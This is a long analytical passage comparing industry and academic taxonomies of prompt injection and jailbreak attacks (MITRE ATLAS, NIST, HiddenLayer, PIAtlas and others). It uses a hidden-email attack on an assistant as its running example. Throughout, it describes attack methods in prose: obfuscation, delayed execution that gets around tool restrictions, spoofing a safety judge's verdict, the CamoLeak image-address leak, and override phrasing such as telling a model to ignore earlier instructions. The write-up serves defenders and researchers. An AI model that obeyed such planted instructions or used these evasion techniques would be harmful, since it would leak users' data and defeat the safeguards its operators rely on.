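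ATLAS case studies describe particular attacks as a sequence of tactics and techniques. In one, which PromptRiskDB reproduces from MITRE's data, researchers attacked the ticketing software Jira with a malicious prompt. In the step classified as Collection, the prompt made an AI system use one of its tools to read other people's tickets. In the step classified as Exfiltration, it made the system post the tickets' contents in a reply that the researchers could see. ATLAS includes such demonstrations alongside real crimes, so the number of case studies doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

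MITRE gives each ATLAS technique a maturity level. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a Feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next level, Demonstrated, requires a convincing test on a realistic system, and Realized means that an attacker has used the technique in a real attack. The levels can lag behind events. In July 2026 MITRE still labelled the extraction of system prompts as Feasible, even though a user had extracted the prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a public product, years earlier.

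ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 in total. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) lists 170 techniques as of August 2026, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques, because the numbering of the main techniques runs only slightly above 100. Much of the growth concerns agents. MITRE (2026) has also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and has moved to monthly releases, the newest known being v2026.08. Analysts comparing incident reports from different months should therefore check that the reports used the same release.

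### One attack as a chain of techniques

A single email can involve several ATLAS techniques, each at its own point in the attack. The table follows the theft of Maria's notes.

| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger writes the instruction and revises it until it works reliably | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) |
| The stranger makes the text white so that Maria won't see it | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) |
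| The email arrives in Maria's mailbox | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) |
| The assistant reads the email and obeys the instruction | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) |
| The assistant uses its mail tool to send the notes | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) |

Prompt crafting covers the work an attacker does before the victim receives anything. A defender usually can't observe this work, and PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Crafting* lists no mitigations for it. The entry is useful mainly for describing an attack from start to finish. It corresponds loosely to the search method, but it doesn't distinguish an attacker who drafts five versions by hand from one who runs an algorithm overnight.

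Prompt obfuscation includes white text, tiny letters and instructions in a file's metadata, which hide the prompt from people, though the model may read it without difficulty. It also includes encodings such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Encodings can also hide the prompt from automated filters. A filter that reads the raw text will catch a white sentence as easily as a black one but may miss an encoded one.

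MITRE divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques. *Direct* and *Indirect* follow the usual distinction between typed and planted prompts. In November 2025 MITRE added *Triggered*, for prompts that take effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's systems.

"Direct" and "indirect" describe how a prompt reaches the model, while "triggered" describes what activates it. The line in Maria's email is both indirect and triggered, because it reaches the assistant through the email and takes effect when she asks for a summary. MITRE probably intended the new label for agents that start work without a request, for example by processing every incoming email. The distinction helps defenders there because no person is watching when the prompt takes effect.

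MITRE also lists Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094), in which a malicious prompt tells the model to act later. This can get around a restriction in some agents, which lose access to certain tools during any turn in which they have read untrusted material. For example, an email assistant might be unable to send mail while it summarises a stranger's message. A hidden instruction in that message could tell it to send the user's notes the next time the user writes to it. By then the restriction may have ended, while the instruction is still in the conversation. A defender can block this attack by keeping the restriction in place for as long as the untrusted text remains in the model's input.

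### Jailbreaking in the chain

LLM Jailbreak (T0054) is not in the table because the stranger may not need it. Forwarding meeting notes is an ordinary task, and safety training may give the model no reason to refuse. The attack would involve a jailbreak if the assistant's guardrails blocked the request and the stranger's text got around them. MITRE defines jailbreaking by its effect on the model, which ignores or circumvents its safety behaviour and produces something it should withhold.

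According to MITRE, attackers usually jailbreak a model as a means to another goal. Jailbreaking can be a form of Defense Evasion, when the attacker wants forbidden text or hidden information, or of Privilege Escalation, when the attacker wants the model to use tools on their behalf. MITRE's entry also covers attackers who change the model, a case that IBM's types of prompt attack don't cover. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to refuse less often or remove the guardrails around it, and may then need no special prompt.

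MITRE lists nine common strategies for prompts, including overriding earlier instructions, role-play, fiction, gradual escalation over several messages, strict output formats, encoding, and presenting compliance as necessary for the user's main task. It separately mentions algorithms that automate these strategies or directly optimise a string of tokens. The list resembles IBM's types, but the strategies are only bullet points in a description and have no identifiers, so an analyst who follows ATLAS records role-play, a cipher and an optimised string with the same code. A cipher can also be recorded as prompt obfuscation, since MITRE mentions encoding there too.

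MITRE distinguishes much more finely between the routes by which a malicious instruction can reach an agent. An instruction that arrives through the victim's own public-facing application is Prompt Infiltration (T0093). One that the agent reads on the attacker's website may be Drive-by Compromise (T0078), and one planted in a database that the agent consults is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099). A separate technique covers malicious tools that alter their own answers. A note added in July 2026 explains how to choose between these techniques and acknowledges that two can apply at once.

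This emphasis suits ATLAS's main users, analysts who respond to incidents and need to find out where the text came from, what it could reach and where the data went. They can close a route or revoke a permission without knowing whether the attacker used flattery or a cipher. ATLAS is less useful to people training filters to recognise malicious prompts, because a filter often receives only the text.

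### HiddenLayer separates method from motive

HiddenLayer, which sells security products and testing for AI systems, published its own Adversarial Prompt Engineering taxonomy. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) argue that OWASP's and MITRE's entries are useful at a high level but too coarse to guide defences against particular prompts. They present the taxonomy as a sub-tree under the prompt injection entries of both catalogues, so a company could keep its OWASP or ATLAS codes and add a HiddenLayer technique where it needs more detail.

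HiddenLayer's taxonomy has one part for how a prompt works and another for what the attacker wants. In the first part, a prompt is the actual text. A technique is a pattern that recurs in many prompts, such as forbidding the model to use words it would need to refuse. A tactic is a group of techniques that exploit a similar mechanism. For instance, the tactic Context Manipulation includes inserting a fake earlier conversation and inserting a fake result from a tool.

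MITRE, by contrast, uses the word "tactic" for the attacker's aim. *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) explains that HiddenLayer departed from that usage because the same wording can serve many aims. An order to disregard earlier instructions might precede a request for the system prompt, for another customer's data or for a phishing email. An analyst can see the order in the text but has to infer the aim.

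Version 3, from June 2026, mainly rebuilt the part about motives. The earlier version had a flat list of nine objectives, which Lu acknowledges were not all the same kind of thing. Evading a filter, for example, is something an attacker does on the way to a goal. The new version starts from the three traditional concerns of information security: confidentiality, integrity (whether a system behaves as it should) and availability. Under these, Lu names about 22 objectives, ranging from exposing a system prompt to "denial of wallet", which means running up the victim's bill. Jailbreaking is no longer listed as an objective.

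In the update, HiddenLayer also added three techniques. One is Refusal Hijacking, in which the attacker dictates how the model should refuse so that the refusal contains the forbidden information. Another targets systems where a second model judges whether text is safe, by imitating that model's verdict. The company removed four techniques and turned three more into subtypes of others. It removed Zero-Shot Prompting because it overlapped with normal use of a model. Lu argues that a taxonomy with an entry for every possible pattern becomes too noisy to help defenders.

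HiddenLayer's separation of method and motive improves on lists that mix them, but the line between what an analyst can see and what an analyst must infer is less clear than Lu suggests. The third new technique, Pretexting, covers fabricated scenarios that make a restricted request seem legitimate. A dishonest user might claim to be testing a company's safety filters, and an employee who really is testing them might write the same sentence, so the text alone wouldn't show whether the scenario is fabricated. Parker and colleagues accept that harmless prompts may fall into their categories, so a count of Pretexting prompts may include some that aren't attacks.

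### Palo Alto Networks sorts by impact

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, sorts attacks by their impact: guardrail bypass, information leakage, goal hijacking or attacks on infrastructure. Its *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* maps more than 30 techniques to these four impacts, and one technique can lead to several. The company reasons that techniques keep changing while impacts stay much the same, and that most people who work with AI care more about the impact.

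HiddenLayer's version history supports the point about change, since a single release added, removed or demoted ten techniques. Classifying attacks by broad impact has drawbacks, though. Two attacks that leak information probably need different defences if one uses a cipher and the other a forged tool result, but the impact alone doesn't show which defence each needs. It is also hard to assign an impact to a failed attack, because when a guardrail blocks a prompt, the analyst can only guess what would have happened next.

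Palo Alto Networks says its four broad categories capture the full range of prompt attacks. This is easy to believe because the categories are so broad, and it would be a stronger result if they were narrower. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, also reports that some succeeded up to 88% of the time against certain models. That figure comes from the most successful combinations of attack and model.

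### Size depends on what a company counts

The computer security company CrowdStrike names at least 185 prompt injection techniques. In July 2026 it announced 18 new ones and called its taxonomy the industry's largest. CrowdStrike (2026) stresses the danger of instructions hidden in material that agents read. A long list can help a tester who wants to try many variations, but it also makes labelling harder because an analyst has to choose among more similar entries. Lu's objection about noise also applies.

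Whether CrowdStrike's list is the largest depends on what is counted. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy with 507 end categories. Its four authors work at Palo Alto Networks but don't use the company's four impacts. They classify attacks by four kinds of target and six kinds of technique to check which attacks the public tests of AI models leave out. They drew 401 of the categories from 932 research papers and derived the other 106 by reasoning about possible threats. Their scope is wider than CrowdStrike's because it includes attacks other than prompt injection on running models. The totals don't show which list covers more real attacks, because splitting an entry in two makes a list longer without covering anything new.

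### Cisco's combined framework

Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, tried to cover all the risks in one framework. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy each cover only part of the risk. Their framework includes prompt attacks, poisoned data, compromised components, collusion between agents and harmful content. OwnYourAI's *Revolutionizing AI Security* counts 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques in the framework's first version, plus 25 categories of harmful content.

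The levels are for different readers. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* suggests that executives work with objectives, security managers with techniques, and engineers and researchers with subtechniques. Testers can go one level further, to the procedures for carrying out an attack. If the levels fit together, an engineer's finding about one subtechnique counts toward a total that an executive can read. OWASP's list has only the top level, and HiddenLayer's is strongest at the lowest level.

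The complaint about slices is partly fair, because ATLAS does not offer a detailed list of harmful content. But by July 2026 ATLAS had techniques for poisoned tools and for software components that turn malicious after people have come to trust them, so the complaint is now less fair on those points. Broader coverage also may not help every reader. A developer with a week to secure Maria's assistant would get more from OWASP's ten entries than from 112 subtechniques.

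All four companies sell something that their lists help to explain. HiddenLayer says its testers use its taxonomy to plan and report their work, and that the taxonomy's structure can make security products' alerts more precise. The company has a reason to keep the list accurate, since its own staff depend on it, but also a reason to present existing catalogues as inadequate and threats as numerous. The public catalogues also have ties to the industry. MITRE developed ATLAS's September 2025 agent techniques with the security company Zenity, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft have contributed to its recent work.

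The table compares the schemes, with IBM's AI Risk Atlas included for reference. The sizes count different things, so they are not a ranking.

| Maintainer and scheme | Unit | Main axis | Size | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10 for LLM Applications | Weakness in an application | Type of weakness, ranked by importance | 10 entries | 2026 edition (4 August 2026) |
| OWASP, Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Weakness in an agent | Type of weakness, ranked by importance | 10 entries | First edition (9 December 2025) |
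| MITRE, ATLAS | Technique | Attacker's aim at each stage | 16 tactics, 170 techniques | v2026.08 (August 2026) |
| HiddenLayer, Adversarial Prompt Engineering taxonomy | Prompt technique | Construction, with goals listed separately | 3 impacts and about 22 objectives, besides the techniques | Version 3 (June 2026) |
| CrowdStrike, prompt injection taxonomy | Named injection technique | Technique | 185 or more techniques | Update of July 2026 |
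| Palo Alto Networks, prompt attack taxonomy | Impact | What the attack achieves | 4 impacts, more than 30 techniques mapped to them | April 2025 |
| Cisco, Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Objective, technique and subtechnique | Attacker's objective | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques (version 1) | Version 2 (September 2026) |
| IBM, AI Risk Atlas | Risk | Where the risk originates | 95 risks, 9 of them prompt attacks (July 2025) | Web pages without a version number |

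## How academic taxonomies sort the same attacks

Researchers began to classify attacks on machine learning long before chatbots, and their categories still shape the official American terminology. Newer academic schemes for prompt attacks depart from those categories. Some sort attacks by their wording, others by the attacker's access or by the stage the attack has reached.

### Attacks on machine learning before chatbots

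Early research dealt with predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks came in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. Marco Barreno and colleagues published an early classification of attacks in 2006. A 2018 survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli sorted attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

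A company's spam filter can illustrate the main categories. In an evasion attack, a spammer alters a message until the filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the spammer slips misleading messages into the filter's training data. One kind of poisoning installs a backdoor, so that the filter works normally until a message contains a chosen phrase. In a privacy attack, someone queries the trained filter to learn about its training data, such as whether it included a particular email. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to build a copy of the filter. Vassilev and colleagues also count extraction as a privacy attack, and note that it often leads to other attacks, because an attacker can use a good copy to plan them.

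Academic taxonomies classify each kind of attack by the attacker's goal and the capability it requires. Evading an email filter violates integrity, because the filter gives a wrong verdict, and it requires control over the message. A backdoor also violates integrity, but the attacker needs control over both the training data and a later message. This classification helps a defender work out which attacks are feasible. If a company trains its filter only on mail that its own staff have checked, outsiders will find it hard to install a backdoor, but they can still try evasion.

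### What carries over to prompts

Availability, integrity and privacy are still useful categories for an attacker's goals when the target is a language model, and how much the attacker knows about the model still matters. The categories for the attacker's capabilities needed more revision. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list testing data control, the ability to change the inputs of a finished model. Their list for generative AI omits this because a language model's input comes from several parties. An attacker may instead have query access, the ability to talk to the model, or resource control, the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read.

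Two assumptions behind evasion don't carry over well to generative models. The first is that an attack starts from a normal input. Researchers usually want an adversarial example to resemble the original, such as a stop sign that people still recognise but a car's vision system classifies as a speed limit sign, so they can measure how much the attacker had to change. A prompt written from scratch has no original to compare it with. The second assumption is that the input has a correct label, which makes it easy to tell whether the attack worked. With a chatbot, somebody has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

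Academic taxonomies still separate attacks during training from attacks on a finished model, but a single attack can involve both. For example, an attacker might poison the training data so that a chosen word later works as a universal jailbreak. An analyst who saw only the prompt would notice an odd word that seemed harmless.

### NIST's four objectives

Vassilev and colleagues apply this structure to generative AI in their March 2025 taxonomy, which classifies attacks by four objectives and by the capabilities each attack requires. Three of the objectives are traditional, and the taxonomy adds a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around technical restrictions set by the system's owner. This category has little relevance to a spam filter, because the filter has no abilities that its owner wants to withhold.

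They also distinguish between direct prompting attacks, which come from the main user, and indirect prompt injection. The table applies both distinctions to Maria's email assistant.

| Objective | Direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | An employee's prompt keeps the model computing for so long that colleagues have to wait | A hidden line in an email makes the assistant do a slow task before it answers Maria |
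| Integrity | An employee manipulates the assistant's tools to alter a company database | A hidden line makes the assistant give Maria a false summary |
| Privacy | An employee extracts the system prompt | A hidden line makes the assistant forward Maria's notes |
| Misuse | An employee gets the assistant to write phishing emails despite its safety training | None in NIST's index |

Direct prompt injection is narrower than direct prompting. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" only when the user's text is added to more trusted instructions, such as a system prompt. So a harmful request to a model with no system prompt can be a direct prompting attack without being an injection.

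Each kind of attack keeps the same identifier under every objective. Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under all four, so an incident report that cites only this number doesn't identify the attacker's objective. The index uses "prompt injection" for what the main text calls direct prompting attacks, and it omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which the main text uses for attacks on availability. In June 2025 NIST announced that the report by Vassilev and colleagues contained an error on the page where the index begins, and promised to correct it in a future version.

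Below the level of objectives, the taxonomy becomes less consistent. Vassilev and colleagues divide direct prompting techniques by search method into optimisation-based attacks, manual methods and automated attacks that use another model. They then divide the manual methods by why safety training fails, and subdivide those groups by how the prompt is constructed, with entries such as role-play and special encoding. A role-play prompt is thus classed as a manual method if a person wrote it, but as an automated attack if another model produced the same text.

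### What changed from the previous edition

The previous edition (NIST, 2024) called the fourth objective abuse, which meant repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, for instance to produce hate speech or malware. The 2025 definition depends instead on whether the attacker got around a restriction. Someone who writes hate speech with an unrestricted model would have committed an abuse violation under the old definition but has not enabled misuse under the new one, because there was no restriction to get around. The new definition is easier to apply to a security incident but less informative about models that developers release without safeguards.

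"Direct prompt injection" also used to have a broader meaning. In 2024 it covered any text a user wrote to alter the model's behaviour, and NIST defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection intended for abuse. The term for that broader meaning is now "direct prompting attack". Reports that follow different editions may therefore use "direct prompt injection" for different sets of attacks.

Model control replaced source code control among the capabilities. It includes access to published weights and to services that let customers retrain a model, and an attacker can use either to train away the model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues also dropped a section on file formats that can run malicious code when someone loads a downloaded model, probably because they now leave ordinary software flaws to conventional security taxonomies. Cisco, whose employees Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce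 co-wrote the new edition, describes the index as one of the major additions because it lets other documents refer to a particular attack.

In the 2024 presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev planned yearly updates. The 2025 edition came 14 months after its predecessor, and researchers were still citing it in autumn 2026. Its only section on agents is short and describes research on their security as in its early stages. OWASP and MITRE have since added far more on that subject.

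### How PIAtlas arrives at six classes

In PIAtlas, their 2026 taxonomy of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks only by how they are constructed. They set aside goal, delivery and search method, which NIST's scheme combines. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply, rather than starting from a list of known attacks.

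To answer this, they divide a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions. The model has to read the text, work out who wrote it, recognise it as an instruction and rank it against any others, consider the reasons to comply, judge whether the request suits the situation, and choose a form for its answer. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, which an attacker can change. The table applies the resulting classes to the email that asks Maria's assistant to forward her notes.

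| The model's decision | Class | What the stranger could do | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | Obfuscation | Write the request in a cipher or another language | Decode text before filtering it |
| Attributes it to a source | Structural spoofing | Format the request like a message from the developer or the output of a tool | Mark off untrusted text |
| Recognises and ranks the instruction | Instruction manipulation | Give a plain order, or cancel the earlier instructions | Train models to rank instructions by source |
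| Weighs the reasons to comply | Social engineering | Claim that Maria's manager urgently needs the notes | Verify authority outside the prompt |
| Judges the request within its situation | Scenario framing | Claim that the assistant is running in a simulation | Train models to behave the same in any scenario |
| Chooses the form of its response | Output coercion | Forbid the assistant to ask Maria for confirmation | Check the model's outputs |

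According to Damianakis and Psounis, each class exploits something that makes models useful. Structural spoofing works because training teaches a model to rely on the format of a conversation, so text that imitates the format can carry the same authority. Scenario framing works because a model learned its safety behaviour in the role of an assistant, and a convincing change of role or world may weaken that behaviour. Output coercion works because a model tends to continue what it has begun, so it may carry on once the attacker has steered it past the point where it would have refused.

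The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class separates its techniques by one criterion. Social engineering techniques, for example, differ by the principle of persuasion they use, and structural spoofing techniques by the trusted element the attacker imitates. The taxonomy includes only techniques that are visible in the text and aimed at the model, which excludes tricks that only fool a human reader.

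The six decisions describe how models behave, and Damianakis and Psounis don't claim that a model contains six separate mechanisms. To support their account, they point out that the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gave guidance on every decision except legibility. This shows that a leading developer thinks in similar terms, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside a model. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion suggest that at least one boundary is less clear than it looks, since the style of ordinary prose can also change where text appears to come from.

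### Rules for difficult cases

A scheme with overlapping categories needs rules for choosing between them, but *Attack Atlas* has few. Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of text rather than whole attacks. When two classes seem to fit a piece, the annotator chooses by asking which part of the text the words change. Only obfuscation can share a piece with another class, because it rewrites the same words that serve the other class's purpose. An attack made of several pieces can have several labels.

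Many of the rules separate attacks that look alike:

- A claim of authority is structural spoofing if the attacker makes it through tags or a fake tool result, and social engineering if the attacker makes it in prose.
- Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but a person who claims a role for themselves is using social engineering.
- Arguing the model out of a refusal is social engineering, while simply forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.
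- Faking what the assistant has already said is structural spoofing, and dictating what it says next is output coercion.
- Asking the model to translate a request is instruction manipulation, but writing the request in another language is obfuscation.

White text and a web page's invisible comments count as delivery, but invisible characters that reach the model as part of its input count as obfuscation.

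Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order. They decode any disguised text first, since the other tests require a readable instruction, and check for instruction manipulation last. None of the tests requires them to guess the attacker's intent, whereas HiddenLayer's Pretexting technique requires them to judge whether a scenario is fabricated. Damianakis and Psounis's test for social engineering only requires the text to offer a claim about the speaker or the real world as a reason to comply. An honest employee's request could pass that test too, so a text with this label isn't necessarily an attack.

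The instruction manipulation label is less informative than the others because nearly every attack in the data has it. Every injection contains some instruction, and an order with no further trick receives only this label. To distinguish attacks, an analyst therefore has to look at the other five classes or at the techniques below them.

Damianakis and Psounis's rules sometimes classify an attack differently from IBM's. IBM's researchers treat many-shot prompting as context overload because of the amount of text, while Damianakis and Psounis treat it as structural spoofing because the examples are invented turns of a conversation. Their rule doesn't require deciding how many examples are excessive, but it groups a prompt containing hundreds of invented exchanges with one that forges a single line from a developer.

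### When six could become seven

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation and treat their coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. None of the categories they examined in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class. They accept that a different number of classes would work, and that someone could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing, though the taxonomy would then no longer separate a reason to comply from a change of situation.

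They would add a class only if a proposed one met four conditions:

1. It works through a part of the model's decision-making that no existing class covers.
2. Nobody can express it as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. A distinct kind of defence targets it.

A proposal that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. Two classes would merge if models turned out to make both decisions at once, or if one class could absorb all of the other's techniques without changing how they work.

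These conditions keep the taxonomy stable, which helps anyone who compares attacks over several years, but they also make it slow to include new attacks. A new mechanism might cause damage before three independent sources have described it, and the fourth condition could exclude an attack because nobody has found a defence yet. Listing such an attack as a provisional class would be more useful than leaving it out or forcing it into an existing class.

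The narrow focus on construction also leaves out important parts of some attacks. In CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that Legit Security disclosed in October 2025, the attacker put instructions in a comment hidden from human reviewers. The instructions made the assistant answer with one image per letter, and the web addresses of those images revealed private source code one character at a time. Damianakis and Psounis label the text as instruction manipulation and output coercion. Their taxonomy doesn't cover the hidden comment or the leak through image addresses, which were much of what made the attack clever. They acknowledge that disclosed incidents commonly include elements outside the taxonomy.

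### Sorting by access and mechanism

In *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 papers and first divided jailbreak attacks by the attacker's access to the model. Black-box attacks, which use only the model's public interface, include rewording a prompt, searching for better prompts, using other models to write prompts, spreading a request over several turns, and exploiting known weaknesses of models. White-box attacks, which use the model's internal workings, involve changing the model itself or using its internal signals to optimise an input.

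This arrangement suits a company deciding what to test. If Maria's company rents a model whose weights the provider keeps secret, an outsider can't retrain that model to remove its refusals. But the company can't rule out the whole white-box branch, because some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Hong and colleagues allow a method to have labels from several categories, so one attack can belong to both branches.

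*Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to one category based on its main mechanism. It separately records the attacker's access and whether the attacker works on individual tokens or whole prompts. Using a single label makes counting easier because the categories add up to the total, but it hides combinations of mechanisms, and two people may disagree about which mechanism is the main one. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also groups jailbreaks by primary mechanism, into seven families, including data poisoning. Damianakis and Psounis would exclude that family because it doesn't describe how a prompt is constructed.

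Hong and colleagues also tested 20 attacks on 11 models, and their results give reason not to rank categories by success rate. One category could appear stronger than another and then fall behind when they excluded a single method. Some attacks had low success rates because the model failed to carry out the altered request rather than refused it. A model that can't decode a cipher may therefore appear safe against cipher attacks, even though a later model that can decode it could be vulnerable.

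### Sorting by stage or purpose

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term "prompt injection" is now applied to too many things. It compares recent attacks to malware and divides them into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the objective. The framework resembles MITRE's tactics but was designed for attacks that begin with a prompt.

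In this scheme, prompt injection is the first stage and ends once the attacker's text is in the model's input. Jailbreaking is the second, and it gives the attacker abilities the model would otherwise withhold. Reconnaissance comes after these stages, whereas in conventional hacking attackers usually study a target before they break in. The prompt itself directs the model to find out what data and tools it can reach. Persistence means the instructions survive in memory or stored documents, and lateral movement means they spread to other applications or users.

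The theft of Maria's notes might involve only two stages. The email gets an instruction into the assistant's input, and the assistant sends the notes. Brodt and colleagues allow for this, since an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to make the model do something it would do anyway. They describe the chain as an aid to structured thinking and accept that attackers can skip or combine stages.

The researchers examined 36 studies and incidents and concluded that many attacks now cross at least four stages. They give the number of such attacks as at least 21 in their abstract but at least 15 in their introduction. Even the lower figure would support their main practical point, that a company should not rely on stopping the initial injection. The company could also limit what an assistant remembers and which other systems it can contact. But published demonstrations tend to be ambitious, so these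 counts don't show how many stages a typical criminal attack involves.

*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorts prompts by purpose instead, and criticises earlier schemes for focusing on surface form. Several models vote on which familiar kind of cyberattack, such as phishing or denial of service, each harmful prompt matches. A security team can connect these labels to threats it already tracks, but they would not help it find out whether its filter misses ciphers, because a cipher can conceal a request of any of these kinds.

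### What researchers and risk managers need

A researcher who tests a filter needs to change one property while holding the others constant. If the filter blocks a plain request for Maria's notes but misses the same request in Morse code, the obfuscation explains the difference. If the test also changed the goal from theft to phishing, either change could explain it. PIAtlas suits such tests because it keeps the request separate from the construction. Researchers can also work with 131 sub-techniques, especially if a program does most of the labelling.

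A risk manager is usually responsible for a system and has to decide which losses would matter, who can prevent them and how much to spend. NIST's objectives are a better starting point for these decisions, since "privacy compromise" already names a type of loss, but they don't indicate how serious that loss would be. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the system and its use. The manager also needs names that stay the same between annual reviews, so a change in the meaning of "direct prompt injection" would probably cause more trouble than a missing sub-technique.

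The manager's categories may need less detail, but to apply them the manager needs information that isn't in the text of the attack and that a researcher can often ignore. To assess the hidden line in Maria's email, the manager has to know what else is in her mailbox, whether the assistant can send mail without approval, and whether an injected instruction would carry over into her next session.

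The researcher and the manager can still share records if they record each property of an attack in a separate field. The collection of attacks that accompanies PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis) similarly has separate fields for direct or indirect placement, human or algorithmic authorship, and the type of application. A company could add fields for the attacker's objective and the stage the attack reached. The researcher could then select every attack that uses a cipher, and the manager could select every attack that exposed confidential mail. Some of the added fields would remain blank, because the victim of an attack rarely learns how the attacker found the text.

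## Instruction attacks and prompt injection

In an instruction attack, the attacker uses readable language to tell the model what to do, and needs no cipher, invented character or optimised string. Different catalogues may classify the same attack as a direct instruction, a prompt injection or a goal hijack, and people use these terms for at least three different situations.

### Why a plain command can work

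In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated prompt injection with an app that instructed a model to translate English into French. When a user typed an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt, the model output the taunt. IBM traces the weakness to instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests in ordinary language. This training lets developers program an app in English, but users also write in English, and the model has learned to follow instructions regardless of who wrote them.

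Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such commands worked on versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and added instructions to print a chosen phrase. The weakest version followed the added instructions in 14% of attempts and the most capable in 59%. This is consistent with the attack exploiting the ability to follow instructions, since a model that often fails to follow the developer's instructions will often fail to follow the attacker's too. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, a 2023 survey, gives the same explanation. However, the experiment covered only five models from one company, so its results can't separate the effect of instruction-following ability from that of size or other differences in training.

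The details of the command also affected the success rate. Adding a ten-character separator between the developer's text and the attacker's raised it from 44% to 59%. The most capable model printed a harmless phrase in 70% of attempts but a violent one in only 49%, so even this early model was somewhat sensitive to the phrase's content.

### Three attacks that share a name

In a bare harmful request, a user openly asks for something the model should refuse. For example, an employee might ask their company's email assistant to write a phishing message. The request doesn't override any earlier instruction, and only the model's guardrails can prevent it from complying.

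In an instruction override, the attacker tries to cancel instructions that the model already has. Suppose a developer's system prompt forbids the assistant to discuss salaries. A user might tell the assistant to disregard the developer's rules and then ask what a coworker earns.

A planted command is one an attacker puts in material the model will read, like the hidden line in the stranger's email to Maria. The attacker takes no part in the conversation, and the conflict in the example is between the stranger and Maria.

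A planted command can include an override but doesn't need one. The line in Maria's email could tell the assistant to forget her request for a summary, or it could just add a task. A bare request and an override differ in how they are written, while a planted command differs from both in how it reaches the model. Much of the confusion over names comes from treating the three as if they differed in only one way.

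"Prompt injection" originally had a narrower meaning than it often has now. The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison introduced the name "prompt injection" that September, by analogy with SQL injection. The analogy only holds when trusted instructions are joined to untrusted text, so the original meaning covers instruction overrides and planted commands but not a bare request to a model without a system prompt.

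### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Perez and Ribeiro classified prompt injection by its result. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model abandon its task and print something else. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it reveal the system prompt. Both attacks can begin with the same instruction to ignore the preceding text, so the two terms describe the attacker's goal rather than how the prompt is written.

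Leaking was harder to achieve than hijacking. Directly telling the model to print its earlier instructions worked in 3% of attempts, while asking it to spell-check them worked in 24%. Both requests had the same goal, so an analyst who recorded only "prompt leaking" would miss the change in wording that raised the success rate.

People also disagree about how much harm a leaked prompt does. IBM lists prompt leaking as a separate prompt attack, and its *Prompt leaking risk for AI* warns that an attacker might obtain personal information or intellectual property, or copy some of what the model does. According to Respan, which sells tools for testing AI applications, OWASP's position is that developers should never treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. On that view, the mistake was putting anything valuable in the prompt. OWASP's 2026 edition still keeps an entry for such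 leaks and extends it to other hidden material, such as policy documents and descriptions of the tools a model can use.

Perez and Ribeiro counted an attack as "goal hijacking" if it made a model print a given phrase, but the term has since acquired other meanings. OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack concerns an agent that pursues the wrong aim, perhaps over many steps.

### The six instruction attacks of Sun and colleagues

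The term "instruction attack" comes from *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. They defined eight ordinary safety topics, such as insults and physical harm, and six instruction attacks that they expected models to handle less well. The table paraphrases one of their examples for each attack.

| Type | Example | What defines the type |
|---|---|---|
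| Goal hijacking | The user asks whether junk food is healthy, then orders the model just to repeat that it is | A later order replaces an earlier request |
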